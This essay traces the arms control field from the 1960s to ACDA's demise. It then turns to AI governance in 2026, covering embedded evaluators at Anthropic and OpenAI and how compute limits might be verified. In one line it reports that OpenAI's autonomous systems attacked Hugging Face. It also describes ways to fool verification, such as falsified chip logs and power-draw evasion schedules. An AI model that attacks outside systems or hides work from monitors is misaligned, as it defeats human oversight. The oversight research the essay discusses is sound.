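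The agency also wanted to try out inspection in the field before a treaty depended on it. Founders such as Feld and Wiesner had estimated on paper what inspectors might find. A field test could show how long a search took, what the inspectors missed and how much they disrupted the site. In fiscal year 1963 the agency paid Raytheon $78,120 to extend its zonal study to planning such tests, and it set aside $425,000 for technical analysis and planning by the Defense Department. It also hired Bendix to plan a test of inspection at missile factories. For the following year it proposed to spend $2.4 million on field test research, more than a fifth of its research budget. By the end of 1963, however, its field test programme, Project Cloud Gap, had produced only an outline of test plans.

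Those plans assumed general and complete disarmament, and so did most of the agency's research in its first two years. In the September 1962 Senate hearings, *Arms Control and Disarmament*, Paul Nitze of the Defense Department said that nobody in the executive branch had been optimistic about achieving complete disarmament within a few years. Foster told the same senators that the Soviet four-year timetable was wholly unrealistic. The agency was therefore spending much of its effort on an agreement that neither official expected soon. Some of the work would still be useful for smaller agreements, since inspectors would have to count missiles under a partial limit too. In 1963 the agency decided to concentrate on single measures because of the partial test ban treaty and the hot line.

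### The Cambridge appointees

The best-known members of the Cambridge groups who joined the Kennedy administration went to the White House and the large departments rather than to the agency.

| Name | Background | Post under Kennedy |
|---|---|---|
| McGeorge Bundy | Dean at Harvard | National security adviser |
| Carl Kaysen | Economist at Harvard | Bundy's deputy |
| Walt Rostow | Economic historian at MIT | Bundy's deputy, then head of policy planning at the State Department |
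| Jerome Wiesner | Engineer at MIT | Science adviser |
| Abram Chayes | Lawyer at Harvard | Legal adviser at the State Department |
| Henry Rowen | RAND strategist and member of the Harvard–MIT seminar | Deputy assistant secretary of defense |
| John McNaughton | Lawyer at Harvard | General counsel of the Defense Department by 1962 |

These posts probably gave them more influence than jobs at the agency would have. Bundy saw the president constantly, while Foster had to compete for Kennedy's attention. The appointments also gave Foster people in other offices who understood his proposals. In December 1962, for example, he recommended for the second time that the United States stop testing in the atmosphere. Kaysen liked the idea, sounded out the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies, and briefed Bundy. Kennedy announced the policy in June 1963.

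### A small agency beside the Pentagon

The agency depended heavily on the Defense Department in its work on the test ban in 1962. That spring its staff began to reconsider the American plan for monitoring tests, which still relied largely on data from before 1958. In June they asked the Defense Department to reassess the results of Project Vela. By then Vela had cost about $90 million, more than ten times what Congress gave the agency in its first two fiscal years.

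The reassessment showed that distant instruments could detect underground explosions better than experts had thought, so the network could have fewer stations and put more of them outside the Soviet Union. It also showed that the earlier American estimate of how many Soviet earthquakes might be mistaken for explosions was several times too high. Soviet experts had argued in 1959 that the American estimate was far too high. Inspectors would still have to visit some suspicious sites, but not as many.

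Foster then had to persuade the Committee of Principals, the senior officials who decided arms control policy before it went to the president. The committee had five members when Humphrey described it in 1960 and nine by 1962, including Foster, Bundy, Wiesner and the heads of the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff accompanied the Secretary of Defense. After long discussions, some of them with Kennedy, the United States and Britain submitted two draft treaties in Geneva on 27 August. One banned all nuclear tests, and the other allowed them underground. The agency had drafted both, but it needed the Defense Department's data to make the technical case for the new monitoring plan.

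The agency's administrative history records many delays in getting data from other departments, one longer than two years. An executive order of August 1962 required departments to coordinate their arms control research with the agency, but several showed "only token compliance". The Defense Department could also avoid coordination by not labelling a study as arms control. The agency later overcame most of its difficulties getting military data, but it still learned of relatively few of the department's relevant studies.

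Krepon, who worked at the agency in the late 1970s, writes that it never felt independent and was "seriously overmatched" by the Pentagon. Goodby, who worked there from 1961 to 1963, agrees that it had a tiny fraction of the staff of the departments it dealt with, and he recalls that the White House almost always called its papers "State Department" papers. But he argues that the agency kept the test ban on Kennedy's agenda when other senior officials had different priorities, and that without the agency the decisive steps would probably not have come until a second term.

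This is a strong claim from a participant, and Goodby says much the same about pressure from the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan. The two influences are hard to separate from each other or from Kennedy's own interest in a ban. There is firmer evidence that the agency was better prepared than its predecessors. In January 1960 the State Department was left without a policy days before an important meeting. In July 1963 the negotiators in Moscow had a text that the agency's lawyers had drafted a year earlier, and they finished in ten days.

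The larger departments responded by opening their own arms control offices. Goodby thought they did this partly to compete with the agency. These offices made it harder for the agency to lead, but also created more government jobs for people who knew the subject.

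## The field after 1963 and what it achieved

The field's greatest weakness was its ignorance of Soviet thinking, and the new government jobs of the early 1960s did little to change that. Paul Doty, the Harvard chemist who had written about the smaller powers for Daedalus, tried to remedy it by talking to Soviet scientists directly. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences had been trying to organise such talks since 1961, first under Richard Leghorn, an expert on aerial reconnaissance, and then under Brennan. Doty took over the effort in 1963, and the Ford Foundation agreed to fund it.

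### Private talks with Soviet scientists

Doty's counterpart in Moscow was Mikhail Millionshchikov, vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. According to *RG XXI-B*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' guide to the group's papers, the two sides first met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 7 to 20 June 1964. They spoke off the record about international tension, the spread of nuclear weapons and missile defences.

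The Americans prepared much more thoroughly than the delegations of 1958 had. They wrote information sheets in Russian, collected biographies of their guests and surveyed what Soviet authors had recently published about American arms control research. The session papers show how far apart the two sides still were. Jeremy Stone, one of the Americans, had written on eliminating only bombers. Millionshchikov's paper, dated the second day of the meeting, was on the most rational ways of attaining general and complete disarmament.

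The Academy lists a follow-up in Moscow in 1965 and two meetings with Europeans, in Cambridge and in Bavaria. After that the group left most of its Soviet contacts to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs had met since 1957, and turned to the security problems of India and Japan. According to the Academy's summary, direct talks with the Soviet side resumed in October 1969, but the group's files contain a record of a three-day meeting in Moscow at the end of December 1967, when missile defence was becoming the main issue between the two governments. The last meeting was in Moscow in August 1975, after which the Ford grant ran out.

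These talks were private but not very independent of the American government. Members held briefings in Washington before they left for Bavaria and India, and they met Adrian Fisher, ACDA's deputy director, in June 1966. In September 1969 they wrote to Gerard Smith, who had replaced Foster as ACDA's director and was about to lead the American delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). An argument that Soviet scientists made to Doty could therefore reach an American negotiator within weeks. American arguments could presumably reach officials in Moscow in the same way, because the Soviet Academy was a state institution.

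### ACDA's decline and the university centres

Smith's delegation produced two agreements in May 1972, one restricting missile defences and the other freezing the number of missile launchers for five years. Senator Henry Jackson of Washington thought the freeze left the Soviet Union with too many large missiles, and he held ACDA partly responsible. After the 1972 election the Nixon White House accepted Smith's resignation, removed many of the agency's senior officials and cut its budget by about a third. The next director did not lead the delegation. ACDA survived for another quarter of a century but never recovered the position it had held during the first SALT talks.

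After the Cold War, ACDA had few defenders in Congress. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee from 1995, wanted to abolish it along with other foreign affairs agencies. President Clinton agreed to a merger in April 1997, when he needed Helms to allow a Senate vote on a treaty banning chemical weapons. Congress passed a law authorizing the merger the following year, and on 1 April 1999 the State Department absorbed ACDA, taking back the work that Humphrey had wanted to move out of the department.

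By then universities could employ people who knew the subject. In his dissertation on arms control experts, Wilson describes how the founders first established arms control in a government agency and later used foundation money to create major university centres. Franklin Long, who had run ACDA's science bureau, helped start a peace studies programme at Cornell in 1970. Doty planned a Program for Science and International Affairs, and the Academy's files for 1973 and 1974 show an attempt to continue the Soviet-American project under that name. The programme settled at Harvard, where it became the Center for Science and International Affairs. In 1976 it started a journal, *International Security*. Stanford opened its own Center for International Security and Arms Control in 1983.

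In 1960 nearly everyone who worked on arms control had another job. The centres allowed a young physicist or political scientist to spend several years on the subject, publish in a journal that specialised in it, and hope for a post. They were independent of the government but relied on foundations. In September 1968 Long was writing to Feld about asking Ford, which also funded Doty's group, to support Pugwash. If Ford had lost interest, both of the main channels to Soviet scientists would have suffered.

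### The treaties in 2026

Two of the oldest agreements, both from 1963, are still in place, but several of the more ambitious ones have ended.

| Agreement | What it did | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hot line, 1963 | Linked Washington and Moscow directly | In place |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Barred most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons and committed its parties to negotiate on disarmament | In force |
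| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Restricted defences against long-range missiles | United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Eliminated a whole class of land-based missiles | Ended in 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | Limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads | Expired in February 2026 |

Kroenig and Marine (2026) point out in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* that, with New START gone, there are no enforceable limits on nuclear arsenals for the first time since the 1970s. They consider agreements between only the United States and Russia inadequate because China is forecast to have 1,500 warheads by 2035. Setting limits for three countries is harder. For example, if the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia wants as many as the United States, both can be satisfied only if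 China has none.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also under strain. Williams (2026) notes in *Disarmament by Replacement* that its review conference in spring 2026 was the third in a row to end without consensus. The delegates ostensibly disagreed about language on Iran, but she traces the failure to a much older dispute over when and why the nuclear powers should give up their weapons. Williams directs a nuclear programme at a Washington research institute and sits on the UN secretary-general's disarmament advisory board. Jobs like hers show that the field has continued after the loss of its agency and most of the treaties its members helped to negotiate.

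### Three agreements and the growth of the arsenals

The founders' claim to have made a difference rests mainly on the hot line, the test ban and the ABM Treaty. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The two governments agreed on a direct teleprinter link in June 1963 and first used it in a serious crisis during the Middle East war of 1967. Schelling's circle had suggested such a link beforehand, so the idea was available when the governments wanted it, though after Cuba they might well have thought of it themselves.

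The test ban ended the American, British and Soviet tests that spread radioactive debris around the world. It did not stop weapons development, because it allowed underground tests. To win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Kennedy promised a vigorous underground programme and continued support for the weapons laboratories. The United States carried out more tests in the thirty years after the treaty than in the eighteen years before it.

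The case for the ABM Treaty was that missile defences would be far more useful to the side that struck first than to its victim. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the victim's. A defence that can shoot down 100 missiles would barely affect an attack by 1,000, but it could stop all 100 that the victim had left to retaliate with. The treaty allowed each country 200 interceptors at two sites, and in 1974 the two governments halved this to 100 at one site.

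None of the three agreements stopped the arsenals from growing. The American numbers below come from totals the government later declassified, and the Soviet numbers are outside estimates.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | about 18,600 | about 1,600 | about 20,000 |
| 1967 | about 31,300 | about 8,000 | about 39,000 |
| 1986 | about 23,300 | about 40,000 | about 63,000 |

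The American stockpile peaked in 1967, five years before the first SALT agreements, so treaties cannot explain why it stopped growing. The Soviet stockpile peaked in 1986, fourteen years after those agreements. Both have since shrunk to roughly 4,000 warheads each, mainly because the two governments made cuts as the Cold War ended.

Wiesner had written that a few hundred well-protected missiles would be enough, and in 1961, as Kennedy's science adviser, he had a chance to influence the American total. He later recalled arguing, with others on the White House staff, that a far smaller force would serve the same military purpose as the thousand or so land-based missiles McNamara was requesting. McNamara agreed with the analysis but said that Congress would not accept fewer than about a thousand, and the military had wanted about 3,000. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 long-range missiles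 on land and 656 in submarines.

This is one participant's memory of a conversation, but it fits the outcome. It also suggests that the founders had some influence but did not determine the total number of missiles, which came from a guess about Congress. Their argument may have helped McNamara resist the larger request, and many of the missiles went into concrete silos and submarines, as the theory of stability recommended.

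Warhead numbers are a poor measure of success by the founders' own standards. Of the three aims that Schelling and Halperin had set, arms control clearly failed to limit the damage of a war, given arsenals of 63,000 warheads, and probably failed to reduce the cost of preparing for one. The third aim was to avoid war, and the absence of a nuclear war is weaker evidence of success than it seems. If the risk had been 1 per cent every year since 1960, the chance of getting through the 66 years to 2026 without a war would have been 0.99<sup>66</sup>, or about 52 per cent, so the world could have been either fairly safe or lucky.

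### Adler's case for the founders

The political scientist Emanuel Adler argued that the founders influenced American and Soviet policy, an achievement that warhead totals do not show. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) calls them an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about causes and a policy aim, and whose knowledge governments draw on. Because no nuclear war had ever tested a theory, he argues, leaders had to rely on abstract models to know what to expect from one. American experts supplied these models, and the American government selected them as the basis for negotiation. Soviet officials gradually adopted them, and both governments acted on them in the ABM Treaty.

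Adler describes several factions of experts who did not agree about everything but had enough common ground to stand together against their rivals. This description fits the Boston groups of 1960 well. Brennan, however, broke with the others over missile defence. He coined the acronym MAD, for "mutual assured destruction", to mock the policy of leaving both populations exposed.

There is good evidence that the ideas spread within the United States. Publishers printed 20,000 copies of the enlarged Daedalus volume, sold them all and printed more, which was unheard of for such a specialised book. In March 1969 Schelling told a House subcommittee that protecting retaliatory forces had become the main criterion for choosing weapons and for designing an agreement with Moscow. Kahn complained that about 90% of the scientists who spoke publicly on defence or advised the government part-time opposed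 missile defence.

American plans also moved toward the theory. President Johnson's system, Sentinel, would have defended large areas of the country from seventeen sites. In 1969 Nixon replaced it with Safeguard, which used the same radars and interceptors mainly to protect missile silos. Protecting silos helps a country strike back, while protecting cities makes it harder for the other side to do so. But residents near the proposed Sentinel sites had protested against having nuclear-armed interceptors nearby, and according to Wilson the experts joined their rallies. Nixon may have moved the interceptors away from the cities as much because of the protests as because of the theory.

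Adler's claim about the Soviet Union is bolder, and it depends heavily on the order of events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1963 | Analysts at RAND find no sign that Soviet military planners are interested in technical arms control |
| January 1964 | The physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann present a paper on missile defence and the arms race to the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India |
| June 1964 | Doty's group discusses missile defence with Soviet scientists in Cambridge |
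| November 1964 | The Soviet Union parades what appears to be an interceptor missile |
| June 1967 | At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, Premier Alexei Kosygin rejects McNamara's argument against missile defence |
| December 1967 | American and Soviet scientists meet in Moscow |
| June 1968 | The Soviet government says that it is ready to discuss limits |
| May 1972 | Both governments sign the ABM Treaty |

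Kosygin told the Americans that defending one's people was moral and that offensive weapons were the problem. Five years later his government changed its position and agreed to leave nearly all of its people undefended. Soviet scientists had been hearing the American argument since 1964. By November 1971 the Soviet military writer V. V. Larionov was publishing on "strategic sufficiency", the idea that a country needs only enough weapons for a definite purpose.

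The same dates also support a simpler explanation. The Senate voted to fund Sentinel three days before the Soviet announcement of June 1968. Soviet leaders may have decided to negotiate because they were about to face an American defence better than their own, regardless of their views on stability. Adler himself lists several other Soviet motives, including the American lead in technology, a wish for formal recognition of equality with the United States, better relations with the West and savings for the civilian economy. Analysts of Soviet military doctrine disagree about whether it began to change in 1964 or at the end of 1966. If the earlier date is right, the change began around the time of the first private talks, so the talks had little time to cause it.

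Adler was also close to his subject. Harvard's Center for Science and International Affairs, which grew out of Doty's programme, helped to pay for his research, and Schelling commented on it. This does not make his argument wrong, but some of his evidence comes from people who took part in the private talks, and they have an incentive to believe the talks mattered.

### Schelling's complaint

The American idea of stability had much less effect on arms control after the ABM Treaty, even if it did produce the treaty itself. In "What Went Wrong with Arms Control", published in *Foreign Affairs* in the winter of 1985–86, Schelling looked back on the treaty as the high point of a successful fifteen years and thought little had gone right since. American negotiators no longer seemed to have a coherent theory of what arms control was for, and they haggled over numbers without asking which weapons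 made it tempting to strike first.

The launcher freeze of 1972 shows what he meant. It limited missiles but not the warheads on them, and both countries were learning to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. If each warhead has an even chance of destroying a missile, an attacker uses 100 single-warhead missiles to destroy 50, but the same number with three warheads each would destroy 150. The attacker then destroys more missiles than it uses, even though both sides have kept to the launcher limit. The United States more than doubled its strategic warheads during the 1970s under this freeze and its successor.

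Schelling's disappointment contrasts with his 1969 testimony, in which he compared the "serious and businesslike" prospects for negotiation with the fantasy of complete disarmament ten years earlier. He had been right that serious negotiations were coming, but he apparently had not expected them to turn into bargaining over equal totals, which disarmament negotiators had been doing since 1952. One reason they did is that totals are easier to defend in public. A senator can see at once whether the Soviet Union has more missiles, while the argument that some Soviet missiles are safer for Americans than others takes a lot of explaining. The founders had known about this problem in 1960, and neither the agency nor the university centres solved it.

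Schelling blamed a loss of understanding. If he was right, the field's ideas were sound and later officials neglected them. Wilson thinks the founders themselves were at fault.

### Wilson's case against them

Wilson (2025) opens *Strange Stability* with what he calls "the myth of technocratic restraint", the belief that independent scientists held the military and its suppliers in check. He told the Harvard Gazette that this belief became fixed during the Vietnam War, when many Americans had lost faith in their institutions and wanted to think that somebody on the inside was keeping those institutions under control. Wilson instead calls the leading arms controllers "R&D elites", because more research and development was the one thing they consistently recommended.

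Wilson calls their policy the "doctrine of development without deployment", which *Strange Stability* (Matias 2026), a favourable response to the book, takes as its central idea. A scientist could tell the public that a missile defence should not be built and tell the government that it should keep studying one. Opposing construction earned a reputation for independence, while supporting research kept the contracts coming. The contracts could also lead to important science. Wilson shows in his dissertation that consultants studying in secret whether lasers could destroy missiles founded a new branch of physics, nonlinear optics.

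His most damaging example concerns the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, who published an article against missile defence in *Scientific American* in March 1968. The article became a model for later scientists who wanted to criticise weapons policy in public. According to Matias, their first draft had supported the system, and the magazine's editors coaxed them into opposing it. Both men had contracts with weapons makers at the time, and their admirers did not know.

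Wilson understands disarmament as removing the means of developing weapons as well as the weapons themselves, and he thinks this is why the experts' case against it suited their employers so well. He does not try to refute that case in the interview. Some of the experts were openly hostile to disarmament. Publishers Weekly's approving review, *Strange Stability* (2025), quotes one who told a student protester in 1974, "I don't think finding ways of killing people is necessarily bad for society."

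The history of Doty's group offers some support from outside the book. Its first organiser, Leghorn, also founded Itek, which made the cameras for American spy satellites. Satellites made it possible to verify limits on missiles without inspectors on the ground, so Leghorn's business gained from the kind of arms control he promoted, as did everyone else who wanted those limits. An expert's financial interest in a policy is a reason to check the argument for it, but sometimes the argument is good.

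In *Responsibility in scholarship*, published in April 2026, the historian Barton Bernstein (2026) objected strongly to Wilson's treatment of Bethe and Garwin in a January article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He called the article demeaning and questioned its sources, its evidence, its "military-industrial complex" framework and the magazine's standards of review. His objections apply to the book only where it tells the same story in the same way, but they are still important because readers of the book seem to remember the Bethe and Garwin episode best.

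Bethe and Wiesner wanted to ban all nuclear tests, which would have stopped much of the weapons laboratories' most important work. Their position is also hard to reconcile with Wilson's statement to the Harvard Gazette that the experts "always" argued for more research and development to make better weapons. The exception for underground tests came from the dispute over inspections and the demands of the Joint Chiefs, not from Bethe and Wiesner. The ABM Treaty also prohibited the development and testing of missile defences based at sea, in the air or in space, which one would not expect from a doctrine of development without deployment.

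### Evidence that could decide between them

Adler and Wilson partly describe different things. American experts may have both taught the Soviet government to fear missile defences and held contracts to study them. The accounts conflict over why the experts held their views and whether those views changed what governments did. Better evidence could help on both points.

Soviet records from 1964 to 1972 would be the best test of Adler's thesis. If they show that planners in Moscow were writing, before the American defence programme was under way, that Soviet interceptors would provoke a larger American attack, and that they got this idea from scientists like Millionshchikov, then the private talks mattered a great deal. If the records are mostly about the interceptors' cost and poor performance, the Soviet Union probably gave up missile defence for reasons independent of the American theory.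 The documents' dates would matter as much as their contents, because by 1970 Soviet negotiators were hearing the theory officially and had reasons to repeat it.

A historian could test Wilson's thesis by listing each expert's contracts by date and comparing them with what that expert recommended in public and in classified advice. Contracts would look like a cause if experts changed their positions after acquiring them, or if those who worked for missile companies consistently favoured missiles more than those who did not. Boulding and Fromm, who both contributed to Daedalus, offer a small control group because they had no known ties to the military. Fromm favoured disarmament, which fits Wilson's thesis, but so did Feld and Wiesner, who came from the defence laboratories.

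It is harder to find out whether disarmament would have had a better chance without the experts' opposition. Few officials on either side had believed in it, and hidden stockpiles would have been a problem no matter who funded the physicists. Williams observes that states have often given up weapons they no longer needed but almost never ones they still valued. To show that the arms controllers made the difference, a historian would need to find officials who were ready to go further until the experts talked them out of it. Kennedy's first two years are the most likely place to look, because ACDA was then spending most of its research budget on plans for complete disarmament while members of the Cambridge seminar were advising the president.

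## Who works on AI governance in 2026

The founders of arms control are fairly easy to identify because Daedalus printed a note on each of its contributors. No such list exists for AI governance, the work of deciding and enforcing how companies, governments and others may build and use artificial intelligence. The field is also much larger than arms control was in 1960, so researchers have to estimate its make-up from head counts and publications, and each method misses people.

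### Head counts and publications

The most direct count is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, one author's estimate of how many people work full-time on making AI safe. It found 49 organisations with 500 staff in policy, governance and advocacy, and about 600 people on the technical side. The policy side had grown by roughly 30 per cent a year. These figures don't show what anyone studied. Because they cover only safety organisations, they also leave out most of the law professors, civil servants and company lawyers who deal with AI rules as part of a wider job.

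Publications on AI governance come from a broader range of people, including lawyers, engineers and scholars of government, who write mostly in their own fields' journals. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025) found about 6,000 studies on the governance or regulation of AI and analysed 510 that were relevant to the European Union's AI law. *Computer Law & Security Review* had published twelve of the 510, and an engineering journal and a public administration journal had published seven each.

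In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) took 101,919 AI papers posted online between 2014 and 2024 and classified each author by the field of their earlier publications. They then used a program to pick out sentences about ethical or social concerns, such as safety, privacy or misinformation. Such sentences appeared in 35 per cent of papers by teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars, against 8 per cent of papers by computer scientists working alone. But the computer scientists wrote so many more papers that their share of all such sentences rose from 49 per cent in 2014 to 71 per cent in 2024. The share from teams with social scientists or humanities scholars fell from 26 per cent to 4 per cent, while the share from all other teams stayed at about 25 per cent.

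These figures are only a rough guide to AI governance. A paper on detecting hate speech counts as social research here, while a law review article or a think tank report usually doesn't appear. An author's label depends on publications rather than training, so a lawyer who writes mainly for computing conferences is counted as a computer scientist. The paper is also inconsistent about how many teams were interdisciplinary. Its text gives a figure of about 75 per cent, but the caption to its chart says that computer scientists alone wrote most of the papers in every year. The text seems to have the figure the wrong way round.

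Even people with closely related concerns often work apart. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped co-authorship in AI safety, which mostly deals with severe accidents and misuse, and AI ethics, which deals more with fairness and existing harms. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the two groups. When the researchers removed the 100 best-connected authors from the map, those paths disappeared, and connections fell much faster than in comparable random networks. The Boston groups of 1960 also depended on a few people who knew everyone, though they could all meet in one room.

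### Employers and missing data

Employers matter because companies own most of the systems that governments want to control. In *Real-world gaps in AI governance research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2026) compared five leading companies with leading universities. Among 9,439 papers on generative AI, which produces text and images, they counted 1,178 on risk and reliability, or about one in eight. The study compared employers, so it cannot show how many of the papers' authors were economists or lawyers.

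There seem to be no public statistics on the disciplines of people who win AI governance fellowships, take jobs in the field or leave it for other work, or on how much of the field's funding comes from foundations, governments and AI companies. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) shows that a large survey is possible. It covered more than 4,000 AI researchers, but it asked about their attitudes to the technology and did not target governance staff. Until there is a similar survey of the governance field, a claim that it has too few economists, for example, will rest on impressions.

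### Technical AI governance

Technical AI governance is the clearest attempt to join disciplines. It is technical work that supports the governance of AI, such as measurement, auditing and checking that rules are followed. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) sets out an agenda for it. The paper has 33 authors from about 25 institutions, including computer scientists, policy researchers and people who work at companies. In *Daedalus*, by contrast, each of the twenty authors wrote alone.

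Technical AI governance research now has a regular workshop. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) cites a paper from the second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research, held in Seoul in 2026 as part of a leading machine learning conference. Holding the workshop at that conference makes it easy for machine learning researchers to take part, but gives lawyers and political scientists little professional reason to come.

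Much of the work on verifying international agreements comes from think tanks and university centres. RAND, where Wohlstetter studied bomber bases, now employs several of the main authors. Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative has published on verification, and smaller nonprofits have drafted whole treaties. The same names recur here too. Mauricio Baker of RAND, for example, helped write the 2024 agenda, led a long report on verification in 2025 and co-wrote a paper in 2026 on one of the methods it proposed.

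Governments also employ specialists directly. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its American counterpart, in the government's standards agency, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In April 2026 Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* named Chris Fall as the centre's reported next director. Both are best known for testing AI models, and neither has ACDA's authority to negotiate treaties. Neither appears to publish a breakdown of its staff by discipline, whereas ACDA's bureaus at least showed how it divided its work.

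### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, two of the leading AI companies let outside researchers work on their premises. Both had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits companies to working with external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Instead, the company would let evaluators, including METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, see the information and report their conclusions. It asked for evaluators who understood how tests of AI models go wrong and held no shares in the company.

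OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, after the company's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four assessors.

| Company | Assessor | Task | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR, six staff | Assess risks, with employee-like access | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
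| OpenAI | Apollo Research, six staff for four months | Find out whether models try to subvert human control | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what employees say |
| OpenAI | METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | First phase covers only that run |
| OpenAI | Transluce, for six weeks | Review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults | Cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
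| OpenAI | Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

The French technology site Clubic stressed that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but redaction can still keep important evidence from readers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers were in much the same position as the public of 1960, who could read Feld's range for hidden Soviet bombs but not the classified evidence for it.

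OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, can say publicly what OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also treats the right to explain its own limitations as essential.

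NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such assessments and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work.

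Nearly all these tasks are technical. Anthropic's range is a little wider because it also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, who wrote the 2024 agenda with 32 others, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). None of the published assignments covers whether a company's commercial incentives undermine its safety rules. An economist or a sociologist of organisations might be more useful on that question than another engineer.

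### What a limit on training would measure

An international limit on large training runs shows in more detail which kinds of expertise AI governance needs. In a training run, a developer adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model by passing huge amounts of data through specialised chips. The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations it performs, called "compute". To calculate it, an inspector multiplies the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the fraction of that speed the chips achieve, and the running time.

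Governments want to limit danger, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) acknowledges that compute is only a stand-in for it. Ideally, countries might approve a model only after seeing a convincing argument that it was safe, but the field does not understand safety well enough to write such a rule, so the report uses a limit on compute.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for agreements of this kind in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). Four of them set a ceiling on training, ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a thousandfold difference. The choice greatly affects how hard inspectors would have to look. The table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach three possible limits. It assumes chips like Nvidia's H100, running at 40 per cent of their top speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second.

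| Hidden chips | To reach 10<sup>24</sup> | To reach 10<sup>25</sup> | To reach 10<sup>27</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Inspectors could ignore a hidden site with 1,000 chips if the limit were 10<sup>27</sup>, but they would have to find it within a month if the limit were 10<sup>24</sup>.

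The limit would also have to fall over time, because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability halved every year, a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> would have to drop to about 10<sup>24</sup> in just over three years. Sohn had wanted a quick way to amend the technical parts of a disarmament treaty, and an AI treaty would need one even more.

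### Checks at declared data centres

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a country produced its declared models as it claims, that these models have the required properties, that known data centres are doing no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres exist. A government that wants to cheat will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst.

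For data centres that everyone knows about, the report proposes three kinds of technical check.

- **Security features in the chips.** A chip could keep a protected log of the programs it runs. This would give the most complete picture, but only if each side trusted the factory. A supplier could build in a secret way to falsify the log, and older chips might need replacing.
- **Network taps.** Large training runs need thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. A device on the cables could record this traffic and compare it with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines such a device, though only as a schematic design, and it leaves undeclared chips out of its scope.
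- **Power sensors.** Meters could show how hard the chips are working, and inspectors could rerun samples of the declared work on a small computer cluster that both sides trust.

Power sensors are attractive because engineers could fit them to existing equipment and they need not reveal a company's secrets. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how well they would work against a determined cheat. They calculated the largest amount of hidden computation that a power reading could not rule out, as a fraction of the declared machine's capacity. On Nvidia A100 chips this was 1.16, more than the whole capacity, so the reading alone ruled out almost nothing. One evasion schedule that used exactly the expected energy hid computation equal to at least 0.41 of capacity. Under the most favourable conditions, when inspectors could rerun the declared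 work at the settings they had observed, the figure fell to 0.059.

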